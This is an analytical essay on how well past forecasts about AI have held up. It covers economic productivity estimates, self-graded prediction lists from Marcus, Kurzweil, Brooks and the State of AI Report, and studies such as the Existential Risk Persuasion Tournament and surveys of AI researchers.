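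In experiments, AI had saved about 27% of the labor cost of a task. Labor makes up a little over half of the total cost, so the overall saving is about 15%. Multiplying that by 4.6% gives about 0.7%. Acemoglu reduced this to a little over half a percent because the experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and many other tasks are harder.

The 23% is the input most sensitive to faster progress. It came from a study of when computer vision systems would cost less than paying people to do the same visual work. That depends on the price of AI, which is falling quickly. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient every year. Acemoglu's gain would be about 1.5% if using AI became profitable for half of the exposed tasks, and about 3% if it became profitable for all of them.

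The other inputs may be out of date too. The 27% saving comes from experiments with early chatbots and writing assistants, and the 20% comes from a judgment about language models made before agents were in wide use. Doubling the cost saving as well would bring the gain to about 6%. The formula also leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, which matter more now that AI is proving famous mathematical conjectures. But the software firms Chen and Stratton studied did not turn all of their programmers' gains into extra output, so experiments with individual workers can overstate the gain to the economy.

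Acemoglu's forecast may already look too low. The 2024 study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite implies a productivity gain of about 0.07% to 0.5%, after adjusting for labor's share of costs to match Acemoglu's measure. The top of that range is most of the gain he expected over ten years. But the estimate is based on how much time people thought they had saved, and nobody knows how much of that time became extra output.

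### Data centers, productivity and the growth figures

AI has clearly raised American output in one way, because companies are building data centers at a record pace. Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economist, estimated the effect in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), using the Federal Reserve's main economic model. He measured how far spending on data centers, computers and communications equipment had risen above its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, this extra spending was 1.3% of gross domestic product (GDP), but he estimated that it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

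Imports explain most of the difference. GDP counts what a country produces, so when an American company buys a foreign-made server, investment and imports rise by the same amount and GDP doesn't change. Furman estimates that imported equipment made up about 1 percentage point of the extra 1.3%. The economy was also close to full employment, so the model's central bank raises interest rates, which discourages other investment such as housing.

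Rising share prices added about as much again, because shareholders spend more as their wealth grows. Together, the two effects raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. If both reversed, growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. Furman stresses that this is only one model. The sell-off that began in the fall of 2026 may test its estimates.

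Goldman and Acemoglu forecast what workers and firms would do with AI, while Furman measured the effects of building it and of owning shares in it, so these findings don't bear directly on their forecasts. On productivity, Furman sees early signs of a gain but calls them "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues think the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly began before generative AI, although they expect AI to have large and lasting effects later.

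### Which forecasts can be graded

Skeptics have so far been more accurate about jobs and growth, and much more accurate about radiology. But Hinton's is the only one of these forecasts whose deadline has passed.

| Forecast | Window | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton: AI better than radiologists, so stop training them | Closed in fall 2026 | Wrong about jobs, partly right about reading scans |
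| International Transport Forum: 50% to 70% less demand for truck drivers | Open until 2030 | Very unlikely |
| Altman: customer support jobs "totally gone" | No date | Worldwide employment down 5.3% from its peak |
| Amodei: half of entry-level office jobs eliminated | Open until May 2030 | Far short, with weaker hiring of young workers |
| Goldman Sachs: world output up 7% | Ten years, with no fixed start | No large productivity gain yet |
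| Acemoglu: US productivity up by 0.7% at most | Open until 2034 | Consistent so far, but easily exceeded |

The skeptics are ahead partly because most of their claims about jobs amount to "no large effect yet", and forecasts that something won't happen before a certain date have a built-in advantage. Acemoglu took a risk by naming a number, and even a modest gain from AI could prove him wrong. Productivity would need to grow only 0.07 percentage points a year faster because of AI to reach his ceiling by 2034. National statistics are too noisy to detect a difference that small in a single year, so economists may not know for some time whether AI has passed it.

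Goldman's forecast has no fixed end date, because Briggs and Kodnani started their ten years from widespread adoption, not from 2023. Carollo and colleagues find that most American firms still use AI lightly or not at all, so a defender of the forecast could move the starting date each year. If the ten years began in 2026, they would end in 2036.

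## Annual prediction lists and who grades them

Most of the forecasts discussed so far came from interviews, essays and company announcements, and other people checked them later. A few forecasters publish a list of predictions and later grade it themselves. This keeps their failures public, which most executives and commentators don't do. But these forecasters also chose the questions, and they want to score well.

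The State of AI Report has the largest recent record of graded predictions. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition marks them as hits, partials or misses. Of the 69 graded forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were marked as hits, 13 as partials and 23 as misses. Toews (2025), a partner at the venture capital firm Radical Ventures, marked five of his ten predictions right and five wrong in *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*.

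Marcus judged that all seven of his main predictions for 2024 were "pretty much right on the money", with a possible exception for o3, a model OpenAI had announced that December. He counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2010) said that 86% of the 147 predictions for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* were correct or "essentially correct". Brooks reviews his 2018 list every January and color-codes each date as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic, but he gives no total.

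| List | Forecasts | Author's own grade |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, 2018–2025 | 69 | 48%, or 57% with half credit for partials |
| Toews, 2025 | 10 | 50% |
| Marcus, 2024 | 7 | 100% |
| Marcus, 2025, high confidence only | 17 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, 2009 | 147 | 86% |

Marcus appears about twice as good at forecasting as the State of AI Report, mostly because the two differed in how strictly they graded and how hard their questions were.

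### Partial credit and generous hits

The State of AI Report counts a forecast as a partial if it got the direction right but failed a specific condition. Half credit for partials raises the report's score from 48% to 57%, and full credit would raise it to 67%. The effect can be much larger in a single year. The 2025 forecasts produced two hits, five partials and three misses, which gives a score of 20% with no credit for partials, 45% with half credit and 70% with full credit.

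Toews gives no partial credit. He predicted that robotaxis would win a double-digit share of ride-hailing in at least five major American cities in 2025. By October, Waymo had 24% of the market in San Francisco, 16% in Phoenix and 13% in Los Angeles, but only 8% in Austin and 6% in Atlanta, according to the data firm YipitData. Toews wrote "Close, but not quite!" and marked the forecast wrong, though it would have counted as partially correct under the State of AI Report's rules.

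He graded his near misses more strictly than some of his successes. Four of the five forecasts he marked right required only that something get under way, such as "major progress" on AI that can build better AI. He marked that one right even though he acknowledged that nobody had made such a system work yet. All five he marked wrong required a definite result, such as Meta charging for its Llama models or web agents becoming a mainstream consumer product.

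Some of the State of AI Report's hits are generous too. The full list is on the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* page, with a short reason for each grade, and several of the reasons don't support the grade:

- In 2021 the writers predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the best accuracy with a tenth of the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The model they cited was slightly less accurate than the record holder and had about a fifth of its parameters.
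- In 2020 they predicted the first model with 10 trillion parameters. The reason given for the hit is that Microsoft had demonstrated training at up to 32 trillion, which is closer to a test of its software than to a finished model.
- In 2023 they predicted that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of a major chart. They cited one song that had "already" done this and another that reached number 27 in Germany.
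- Also in 2023, they predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models. The list now has "acquires or builds", with a note that the 2024 edition broadened the wording.

The last of these contradicts a promise on the report's accuracy page not to edit the original wording after publication. Counting all four as misses would lower the strict hit rate modestly, from 48% to 42%. Outsiders can find such cases only because the writers publish their reasons.

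The writers say their misses were mostly errors of timing, and this explanation holds up well. In 2018 they predicted that access to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would become part of the US-China trade war. This was a miss in 2019, but chips were central to American export controls by 2022. In 2021 they predicted that Anthropic would become a third leading research group, beside OpenAI and DeepMind, and a year later they graded this a miss, commenting "Not yet." By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had higher revenue than OpenAI.

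Their forecast about humanoid robots was also wrong in direction. In 2024 they expected investment to trail off as companies struggled to find products that customers wanted. Instead it more than doubled, from $1.4 billion to $3 billion in 2025. They say they underrated "narrative gravity in capital markets", or how long investors will pay for a good story. They were right that the companies would struggle to make useful products, as Brooks and some of the companies' own executives have said, but wrong to expect this to deter investors. Marcus made the same mistake about OpenAI's funding. Through 2024, the writers scored 38% on investment forecasts and 75% on forecasts about products, adoption and company behavior.

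### Two graders for one list

In 2025 Marcus asked Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, to critique his 2024 predictions. Habryka reversed each claim and asked whether the original or the reversed version looked more accurate in hindsight. He gave the list 3.25 points out of 7.

| Marcus's forecast for 2024 | Habryka's score | Habryka's reason |
|---|---|---|
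| 7 to 10 models at the level of GPT-4 | 0.35 | More than 20, from over ten companies |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Reasoning models were a massive advance |
| Price wars | 1 | Companies competed hard on price |
| Very little moat, or lasting advantage, for anyone | 0.8 | Unclear, but leaning toward true |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | Plainly correct |
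| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Among the fastest adoptions in American history |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | 0.1 | Nvidia and others made enormous profits |

Marcus called this uncharitable and said the same treatment would make almost any list look bad. Few models matched GPT-4 when he wrote, and his claim that such models would become widespread surprised people. He had also gone "out on a limb" by saying GPT-5 was not imminent, and he got no credit when it failed to appear. He accused Habryka of inventing a definition of profit, and said companies trying AI in pilot projects had not adopted the technology.

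Several readers sided with Marcus on some points. One agreed with him on most of the list, including the two forecasts that Habryka thought most clearly false. Another pointed out that Marcus obviously meant profits from AI models, not from selling chips to the companies that make the models.

The best evidence for Marcus came from a reader who looked up old prediction markets. In January 2024, the markets gave a 76% chance that GPT-5 would come out before January 2025. Marcus predicted otherwise and was right, so a score of zero is too harsh. But his forecast was headed "no massive advance" and mentioned GPT-5 only in parentheses. As one reader noted, a grade based on GPT-5's release would depend on what OpenAI chose to call its reasoning models.

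With half credit for that forecast and full credit for the one about profits, Marcus would have 4.65 points, a fairer score than either 3.25 or 7. Habryka thought four would be defensible and five a stretch.

Most of the remaining disagreement comes from vague wording. "Modest lasting corporate adoption" could mean that adoption would be modest and would last, or that only a modest amount of it would last. Adoption in 2024 was fast, which contradicts the first reading, but it was too early to test the second. How bold other forecasts seemed depended on what the reader already expected. One reader said that people in Habryka's circle had been predicting dozens of GPT-4-level models since mid-2023, so "7 to 10" looked bold to Marcus and timid to them. Marcus would have been right if he had written "at least seven".

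### Definitions that stretch

Kurzweil's 86% comes from 115 predictions he considers entirely correct and 12 he calls essentially correct. He marked another 17 as partially correct and three as wrong.

He counts the 12 near misses mainly because he made his predictions for decades, not particular years, and expected the missing technology to arrive within a year or two. He also argues that his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person through conversation. If one passed in 2033, he says, Kapor would win the money but his own view of the future would still be "essentially correct".

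The second argument has some force, because a forecaster who is four years off is much more useful than one who says "never". But Kurzweil counts near misses as hits, so the 86% doesn't show how often he was late.

He also interprets his predictions broadly. He predicted that by 2009 people would commonly have personal computers embedded in clothing and jewelry, and marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore iPods on their sleeves. He marked "most portable computers do not have keyboards" correct by counting cameras and music players as portable computers.

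Luu graded Kurzweil far more harshly, finding only four correct predictions out of 59, or about 7%. Including three more that he had left out as doubtful would make it seven out of 62. Luu counted a prediction as correct only if every part of it came true. For example, he rejected the prediction that by 2009 people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, because only the book-sized ones existed. Kurzweil marked a very similar prediction about computers with high-resolution screens essentially correct, citing the iPod nano and e-book readers.

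Luu's 7% and Kurzweil's 86% are grades of different sets of predictions, though people often quote them as grades of the same set. Luu has done so himself. *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* gives 7% as the score for the "exact predictions" that Kurzweil claimed to have got 86% right. Kurzweil had graded only his predictions for 2009, while Luu graded a Wikipedia list, cited in an article defending Kurzweil, that included predictions for 2019. Luu is probably right that no fair count would reach 86%, but his 7% doesn't measure how much Kurzweil inflated his score.

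*Assessing Kurzweil* is a closer check, in which Stuart Armstrong and volunteers graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. They rated about 42% true or weakly true and 46% false, and concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment". Luu objects that most volunteers skipped many of the questions, which makes the result noisy. This estimate is still the best of the three, because the graders were outsiders and Kurzweil had claimed credit for the predictions they graded.

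Even the number of predictions is uncertain. Armstrong's group divided Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 predictions. Kurzweil counted 147, and an earlier count of his, described in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, had 108. A grader can treat a sentence that names four products as one prediction or four, which changes the percentage.

Kurzweil admitted to Fortune (2017) that his prediction of self-driving cars by 2009 was a miss, but he called it "not completely wrong" because experimental cars existed by then. By that standard, a laboratory demonstration is enough to make a forecast about a product in general use partly right.

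Brooks stretched a definition to count one of his best-known successes. In 2018 he predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that someone had already published papers about it. He later decided that this was large language models. Both dates fit, since the public discovered these models in late 2022 and 2023, and the paper behind them came out in June 2017. He admits that he had "no idea it would be LLMs" and was lucky with the year. At the start of 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous, he still thought the answer might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

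But language models are a form of deep learning, and Brooks himself describes them as the same sort of network with many more layers. If "beyond deep learning" meant what most readers in 2018 would have understood, the next big thing has not arrived and the forecast is still open.

His other grades in AI and robotics are mostly sound, and he is sometimes hard on himself. He expected a laboratory demonstration of a conversational agent with long-term memory in 2023 at the earliest, and a product in 2025. In January 2026 he wrote that he had been too optimistic, because chatbots still had no real memory of earlier events.

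### What goes on the list

Forecasters can raise their scores by leaving out their failures. Luu points out that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% of them right has 20 correct ones to advertise, and few readers will look for the other 480.

Marcus admits his failures but leaves some of them out of his totals. His 7 out of 7 for 2024 covers only the predictions in a single social media post. In the review where he scored them, he also conceded that he had overstated the coming disillusionment with AI, that he had been wrong about investors, and that OpenAI had not become another WeWork, the office-rental company whose valuation collapsed. He did not count these misses in the score. For 2025 he reported a count for only 17 of his 25 predictions, the high-confidence ones. The other eight included a forecast that AI companies' valuations could start to fall, which missed. High-confidence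 predictions should do better than the rest, so their score is a poor guide to the other eight.

Brooks openly describes a prediction he left out. At the end of 2017, Bitcoin was above $12,000, which seemed insane to him, and he almost predicted when it would fall to $200. He decided against it because he had no expertise in cryptocurrency prices. This was wise, but it also means that his list leaves out any forecasts he doubted enough to drop.

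A list also doesn't score its author on developments that nobody thought to include. Brooks's several predictions about SpaceX's future rockets turned out to be too optimistic, but he made none about the number of launches of its existing rocket, the Falcon 9, which grew by about 38% a year for eight years and astonished him. Someone reading only the graded predictions would conclude that SpaceX had mostly disappointed. Forecasters who mainly respond to hype are especially likely to have such gaps, because they write about claims that others already overstate.

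### Safe forecasts

Suppose a forecaster lists ten things that almost everyone expects, each with a 90% chance of happening. The forecaster will be right about nine of them on average, without knowing anything that other people don't. A second forecaster lists ten things that most people think have only a 20% chance, and five happen. The second forecaster is right only half the time, but gets three more right than most people would have expected.

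Subtracting the expected hits from the actual hits gives a rough measure of what a list adds, which is zero for the first list and three for the second. The State of AI Report makes the same point about its own score, explaining that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing".

Marcus's high-confidence list for 2025 contains many safe forecasts. One of the 17 refers back to three earlier predictions. In 15 of the other 16, he predicted that something would not happen or that things would stay much as they were. In nine, his main claim was that something would "continue". For example, AI models would continue to hallucinate, copyright lawsuits would continue, and American consumers would continue to have little protection from AI.

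Another prediction was that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce, and probably less than 5%. A reader commented that losing even 5% of jobs in one year would be massive. The forecast would therefore have been correct even in a year of historic unemployment.

Some of Marcus's negative predictions were riskier than they look now. His forecasts of no AGI and unreliable agents in 2025 contradicted Musk, who had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Toews, who expected web agents to go mainstream. But few specialists expected AGI in 2025. If they gave it a 3% chance, a correct "no" scored only 0.03 of a hit more than the consensus. Marcus also predicted that GPT-5 would not appear in 2024, when a market gave its release a 76% chance. That scored slightly under 0.76, because he also allowed for a disappointing GPT-5. The GPT-5 prediction was therefore worth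 about 25 times as much as the AGI one, though both add one to a count of correct answers.

The State of AI Report's record shows the same pattern on a small scale. Five of the 69 forecasts were that something would not happen or would stay the same. Four of those were hits and one was a partial, while only 45% of the other 64 were hits. But one of the five was a bold forecast that Nvidia would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm. The companies abandoned the deal in February 2022 because regulators opposed it, and the report's *The Calls We Got Right* page rightly lists the forecast among the strongest.

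The economist Bryan Caplan had a perfect record in Luu's review of futurists, which Luu attributes mostly to conservative bets against people who had made wild predictions. Caplan's opponents believed their side enough to bet on it, but his record is evidence about them at least as much as about his own foresight.

#### Brooks retires his tables

In July 2026 Brooks announced that he would stop reprinting his three long tables of 2018 predictions, because few prediction dates were left and many technologies had developed in ways nobody expected. He also settled seven predictions early, leaving 19 open.

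Six of those seven were no-earlier-than dates, and he marked all six correct. One predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. Their share was below 8.5% in 2025, and Brooks calls his date "probably wildly optimistic". The seventh was a by-date, which predicted that tourist flights to the edge of space would run more than once a week by 2026 at the latest. He missed it because both companies offering the flights had paused them, one to build new vehicles and the other to work on landing people on the Moon. Both dates were optimistic, but only the by-date could be marked wrong for it.

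He will still mention each old prediction when its date comes up, but he will now focus mostly on five forecasts that are harder to grade. They cover the ten years to January 2036, and he describes them as directional. One is that language models that can explain which data led to their answers "will be key" to deployments that aren't annoying, dangerous or stupid. As early evidence, he cites the links that Google's Gemini now adds to its answers. But a link to a web page doesn't identify which training data produced an answer, so after one year he is already interpreting the forecast loosely.

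#### Marcus on 2026

Marcus's list for 2026 is short and riskier than his previous one. His safest forecast is that there will be no AGI in 2026 or 2027, since he doubted that many people would publicly disagree. That forecast looks correct for 2026, and so does his forecast that household robots would remain mostly demonstrations.

His best prediction was that AI would be an issue in the midterm elections for the first time. Opposition to data centers became a major campaign issue, and some of their critics won primaries. The State of AI Report had made a similar but bolder forecast, that this opposition would sway some of the results. It graded that forecast partially correct before the November vote, when the results were still unknown.

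The remaining predictions are much harder to grade. Marcus expected work on new approaches to AI to "escalate", but didn't say by how much. He also expected people to remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble, which is unsettled after the fall sell-off. Finally, he predicted that his 2026 predictions would be less accurate than those for 2025, which depends on how the others do.

### What can be compared

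The percentages can't be compared across lists because the questions differ in difficulty and the graders use different rules. The lists are also too short for small differences to matter. If each forecast were an independent test, Toews's five out of ten would be consistent with a true hit rate from about 24% to 76%, and the State of AI Report's 33 out of 69 would be consistent with a rate from about 36% to 59%.

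Forecasts about the same subject in the same year are a much better comparison, and the lists for 2025 overlap on three.

| Subject | Forecast for 2025 | Marcus's forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web agents | Toews: they go mainstream | Much hype, far from reliable | No mainstream adoption, partly because they were unreliable |
| Robotaxis | Toews: double-digit market share in at least five cities | Limited to a modest number of cities | Double-digit share in three cities |
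| Humanoid robots | State of AI Report: investment trails off | Much hype, nothing like a capable household robot | Investment more than doubled, with no such robot |

Marcus was right about web agents, robotaxis and humanoid robots, but his forecasts weren't equally useful. He and Toews disagreed directly on web agents, and Marcus was right. His robotaxi forecast would have been correct whether Waymo had 2% of the market or 30%. A taxi company reading both lists would have learned more from Toews, who was wrong by only a few percentage points in two cities. On humanoid robots, Marcus did better than the State of AI Report because he expected the hype to continue.

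The direction of the errors doesn't depend much on how strict the grader was, so it can also be compared. All five of Toews's misses were too early, and he still expects most of the events to happen. The State of AI Report's misses were mostly too early as well. Marcus's clearest misses were too pessimistic, and several were about how much money investors would put into AI.

People who grade their own predictions aren't always generous. When Luu reviewed old predictions by the programmer Steve Yegge and scored them at 50%, Yegge replied that people were being too kind and gave himself a lower mark. Outside graders have biases too. Habryka judged Marcus against the expectations of a circle that had predicted rapid progress, and Luu reads predictions more strictly than several of the other graders he discusses. One useful check would be to give half the graders the predictions with their meanings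 reversed. If both groups often marked their versions correct, the predictions would be too vague to score.

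## Studies that score everyone on the same questions

The annual lists for 2025 share only three subjects, so they allow few direct comparisons between forecasters. Collections of famous quotations allow even fewer, because the collector chooses the forecasts. A typical collection, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), covers what its makers call "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September 2026 they had settled five of its eleven forecasts and marked one correct, the forecast that AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

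The four misses were Hinton's prediction about radiologists, Musk's about AI smarter than any human, Altman's about agents and Amodei's about code. People who look for prominent predictions will mostly find bold ones by famous enthusiasts, so one correct prediction in five doesn't show how often enthusiasts in general are wrong. A list of Zitron's boldest claims would make skeptics look just as bad.

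A few research groups have instead asked hundreds of people the same questions, with the same deadlines and rules for settling each answer. The researchers record cautious answers along with bold ones, and nobody picks the examples afterward. The organizers still choose the questions and recruit the participants, which limits what the results can show.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included superforecasters, who have a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by mid-2025.

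Both groups badly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
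| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Forecasters who guessed too high as often as too low would, on average, have given results this good about a 50% chance. But all four results came from the same general improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

The specialists came closer on AI, but they were not better forecasters overall. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the specialists by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that pull carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million.

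The specialists expected faster change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. On questions in their own field, their accuracy was almost identical to the superforecasters'. The superforecasters expected too little progress in software and too much in heavy equipment, which supports the view that the direction of a forecaster's error depends on the subject. The support is only indirect, because none of these results concerns an AI product.

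Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A skeptic who always answered "no change" would therefore have done well in this tournament without knowing anything about AI. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

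The institute also found that people who saw a high risk of catastrophe from AI were about as accurate as people who saw a low one. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. But the accuracy scores combine questions about AI, weapons and climate, so they could hide a link that exists only for AI.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes two forecasting contests that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, organized from 2021 onward. Skilled forecasters predicted scores on tests including MATH and MMLU, and they underestimated progress both times. AI experts underestimated it even more. In the tournament, by contrast, the superforecasters were further off, so neither forecasting skill nor AI expertise has reliably led to better predictions.

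### Short and long timelines

The AI Digest's survey for 2025 tests more directly whether expecting AGI soon makes someone a better forecaster. Epoch AI split the respondents into those who expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030 and those who expected them later. It then compared how accurately the two groups had forecast AI performance on five tests of skills related to AI research, such as fixing software bugs and solving machine learning problems.

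The group with later dates scored slightly better, averaging 0.059 against −0.014 (higher is better). Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, so the gap is tiny. If the two groups were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time.

People with longer timelines tended to forecast lower scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. But some people expect AGI late because they think test scores are a poor guide to it, not because they think the scores will rise slowly. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the startup Mechanize and expects AGI to take decades, disagree about how good a guide the scores are, so a year of test results can't settle their dispute.

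The result also doesn't show that skeptics and enthusiasts were equally accurate. Nine-tenths of the respondents expected such machines by 2040, so most of the "later" group expected them in the 2030s. Epoch AI found only that, among people who mostly expected fast progress, those who expected the fastest did no better over one year.

### Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

Grace's surveys, which also produced the forecast about truck driving, cover a longer period and a less enthusiastic group. In 2016, 352 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences estimated when AI would have an even chance of reaching each of 32 milestones. In the 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded their estimates and found them too early for six milestones and too late for another six.

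Grace repeated the survey with the same wording in the summer of 2022, and 740 researchers responded.

| Milestone | Median forecast in 2016 | Median forecast in 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
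| Beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove new theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

The 2022 group did far worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than they expected and none came on time or late. Some had already happened, including the poker milestone, which the researchers predicted for eight years after a program had reached it. Those may have looked like trick questions, but ChatGPT met five more milestones three months after the survey closed, and the researchers had expected those to take four to ten years.

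Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a distance that sounded reasonable, such as "about six years" for a fairly hard task, whatever year it was. The surveys were six years apart, and the typical predicted date in the second was three years later than in the first. That is halfway between the shift expected if people kept to a fixed date and the shift expected if they always said "six years from now." If he is right, the balanced result from 2016 was partly luck. The two groups were also mostly different people, since only 45 of the 740 had answered before.

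The answers depended on wording too. In 2016 Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. She also asked when machines could do so in every occupation, which she regarded as the same question, and the median answer was 2138.

#### Mathematics

The latest wave, from December 2024, missed by more. The median forecast of over 1,000 researchers was that AI would not solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In September 2026, about 28 years earlier than forecast, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of those problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live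 Science, 2026).

Enthusiasts made this mistake too. Todd, who writes a newsletter about AGI and had argued in March 2025 that it might well arrive by 2030, put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted it. Marcus, a prominent skeptic, called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". He was wrong, but so was nearly everyone in the survey, and it is fairer to judge his mistake with that in mind.

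### Older predictions

Few people had surveyed AI researchers about timing before 2016, so studies of the accuracy of earlier forecasts had to rely on published statements. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of any range, and labeled each forecaster an expert or a non-expert.

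No class of predictor stood out. Predictions within each group often differed by fifty years. About a third of the experts (21 of 62) predicted that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also found little support for the joke that experts predict AI just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

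The mathematician I. J. Good, whose forecasts Muehlhauser traced, followed the more common pattern. In 1962 he expected machines that could rapidly improve themselves by 1978, 16 years away. In 1970 he expected them around 1994, 24 years away.

The study shows that experts disagreed with one another and that their predicted dates were similar to everyone else's. It can't show that experts were less accurate than they would otherwise have been, or which of them will be closest, because nobody knew yet when human-level AI would arrive. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), from AI Impacts, the research group that Grace founded, reports that errors in the analysis cast doubt on the finding that experts and non-experts made similar predictions.

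AI Impacts also warns that published forecasts are biased toward early dates, because optimists are more likely to become AI researchers and people who expect AI soon are more likely to publish a date. Muehlhauser found the collection narrow as well. Of 65 individual forecasts he sorted, 46 came from the field's founders, people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012, or a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s.

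In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists were all asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later than that. No such machine existed by 2022, so more than half of them were too early. Researchers in 2022 made predictions about nearer and easier goals that turned out to be too late.

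Muehlhauser also shows that the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about business, not human-level AI. Companies were buying expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow job. By 1986, one system was saving the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. In 1984, near the height of the excitement, senior researchers warned that inflated expectations could lead to an "AI winter", and funding collapsed a few years later.

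This is the closest historical parallel to the current argument about timing, because useful products were earning money while experts warned of a crash. But it is one case, and today's AI companies are far larger and their products far more general. Muehlhauser's other evidence on skeptics is mixed. He thought the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of AI was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, but he found a 1961 critique by the librarian Mortimer Taube so unconvincing that he stopped reading after four chapters. He admits he can't know whether Dreyfus would have persuaded him at the time.

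### The continuing panel

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has also run monthly surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Because the same people answer repeatedly, researchers can track how their views change as well as check their forecasts.

Several short-term forecasts failed almost immediately. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That score is noisy because, as a reader pointed out, the test set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. But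 Todd reports that AI reached 53% by the end of the year.

Panelists made a smaller version of the mistake in the spring of 2026, when they forecast the longest software task an AI model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The forecasts were of a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes.

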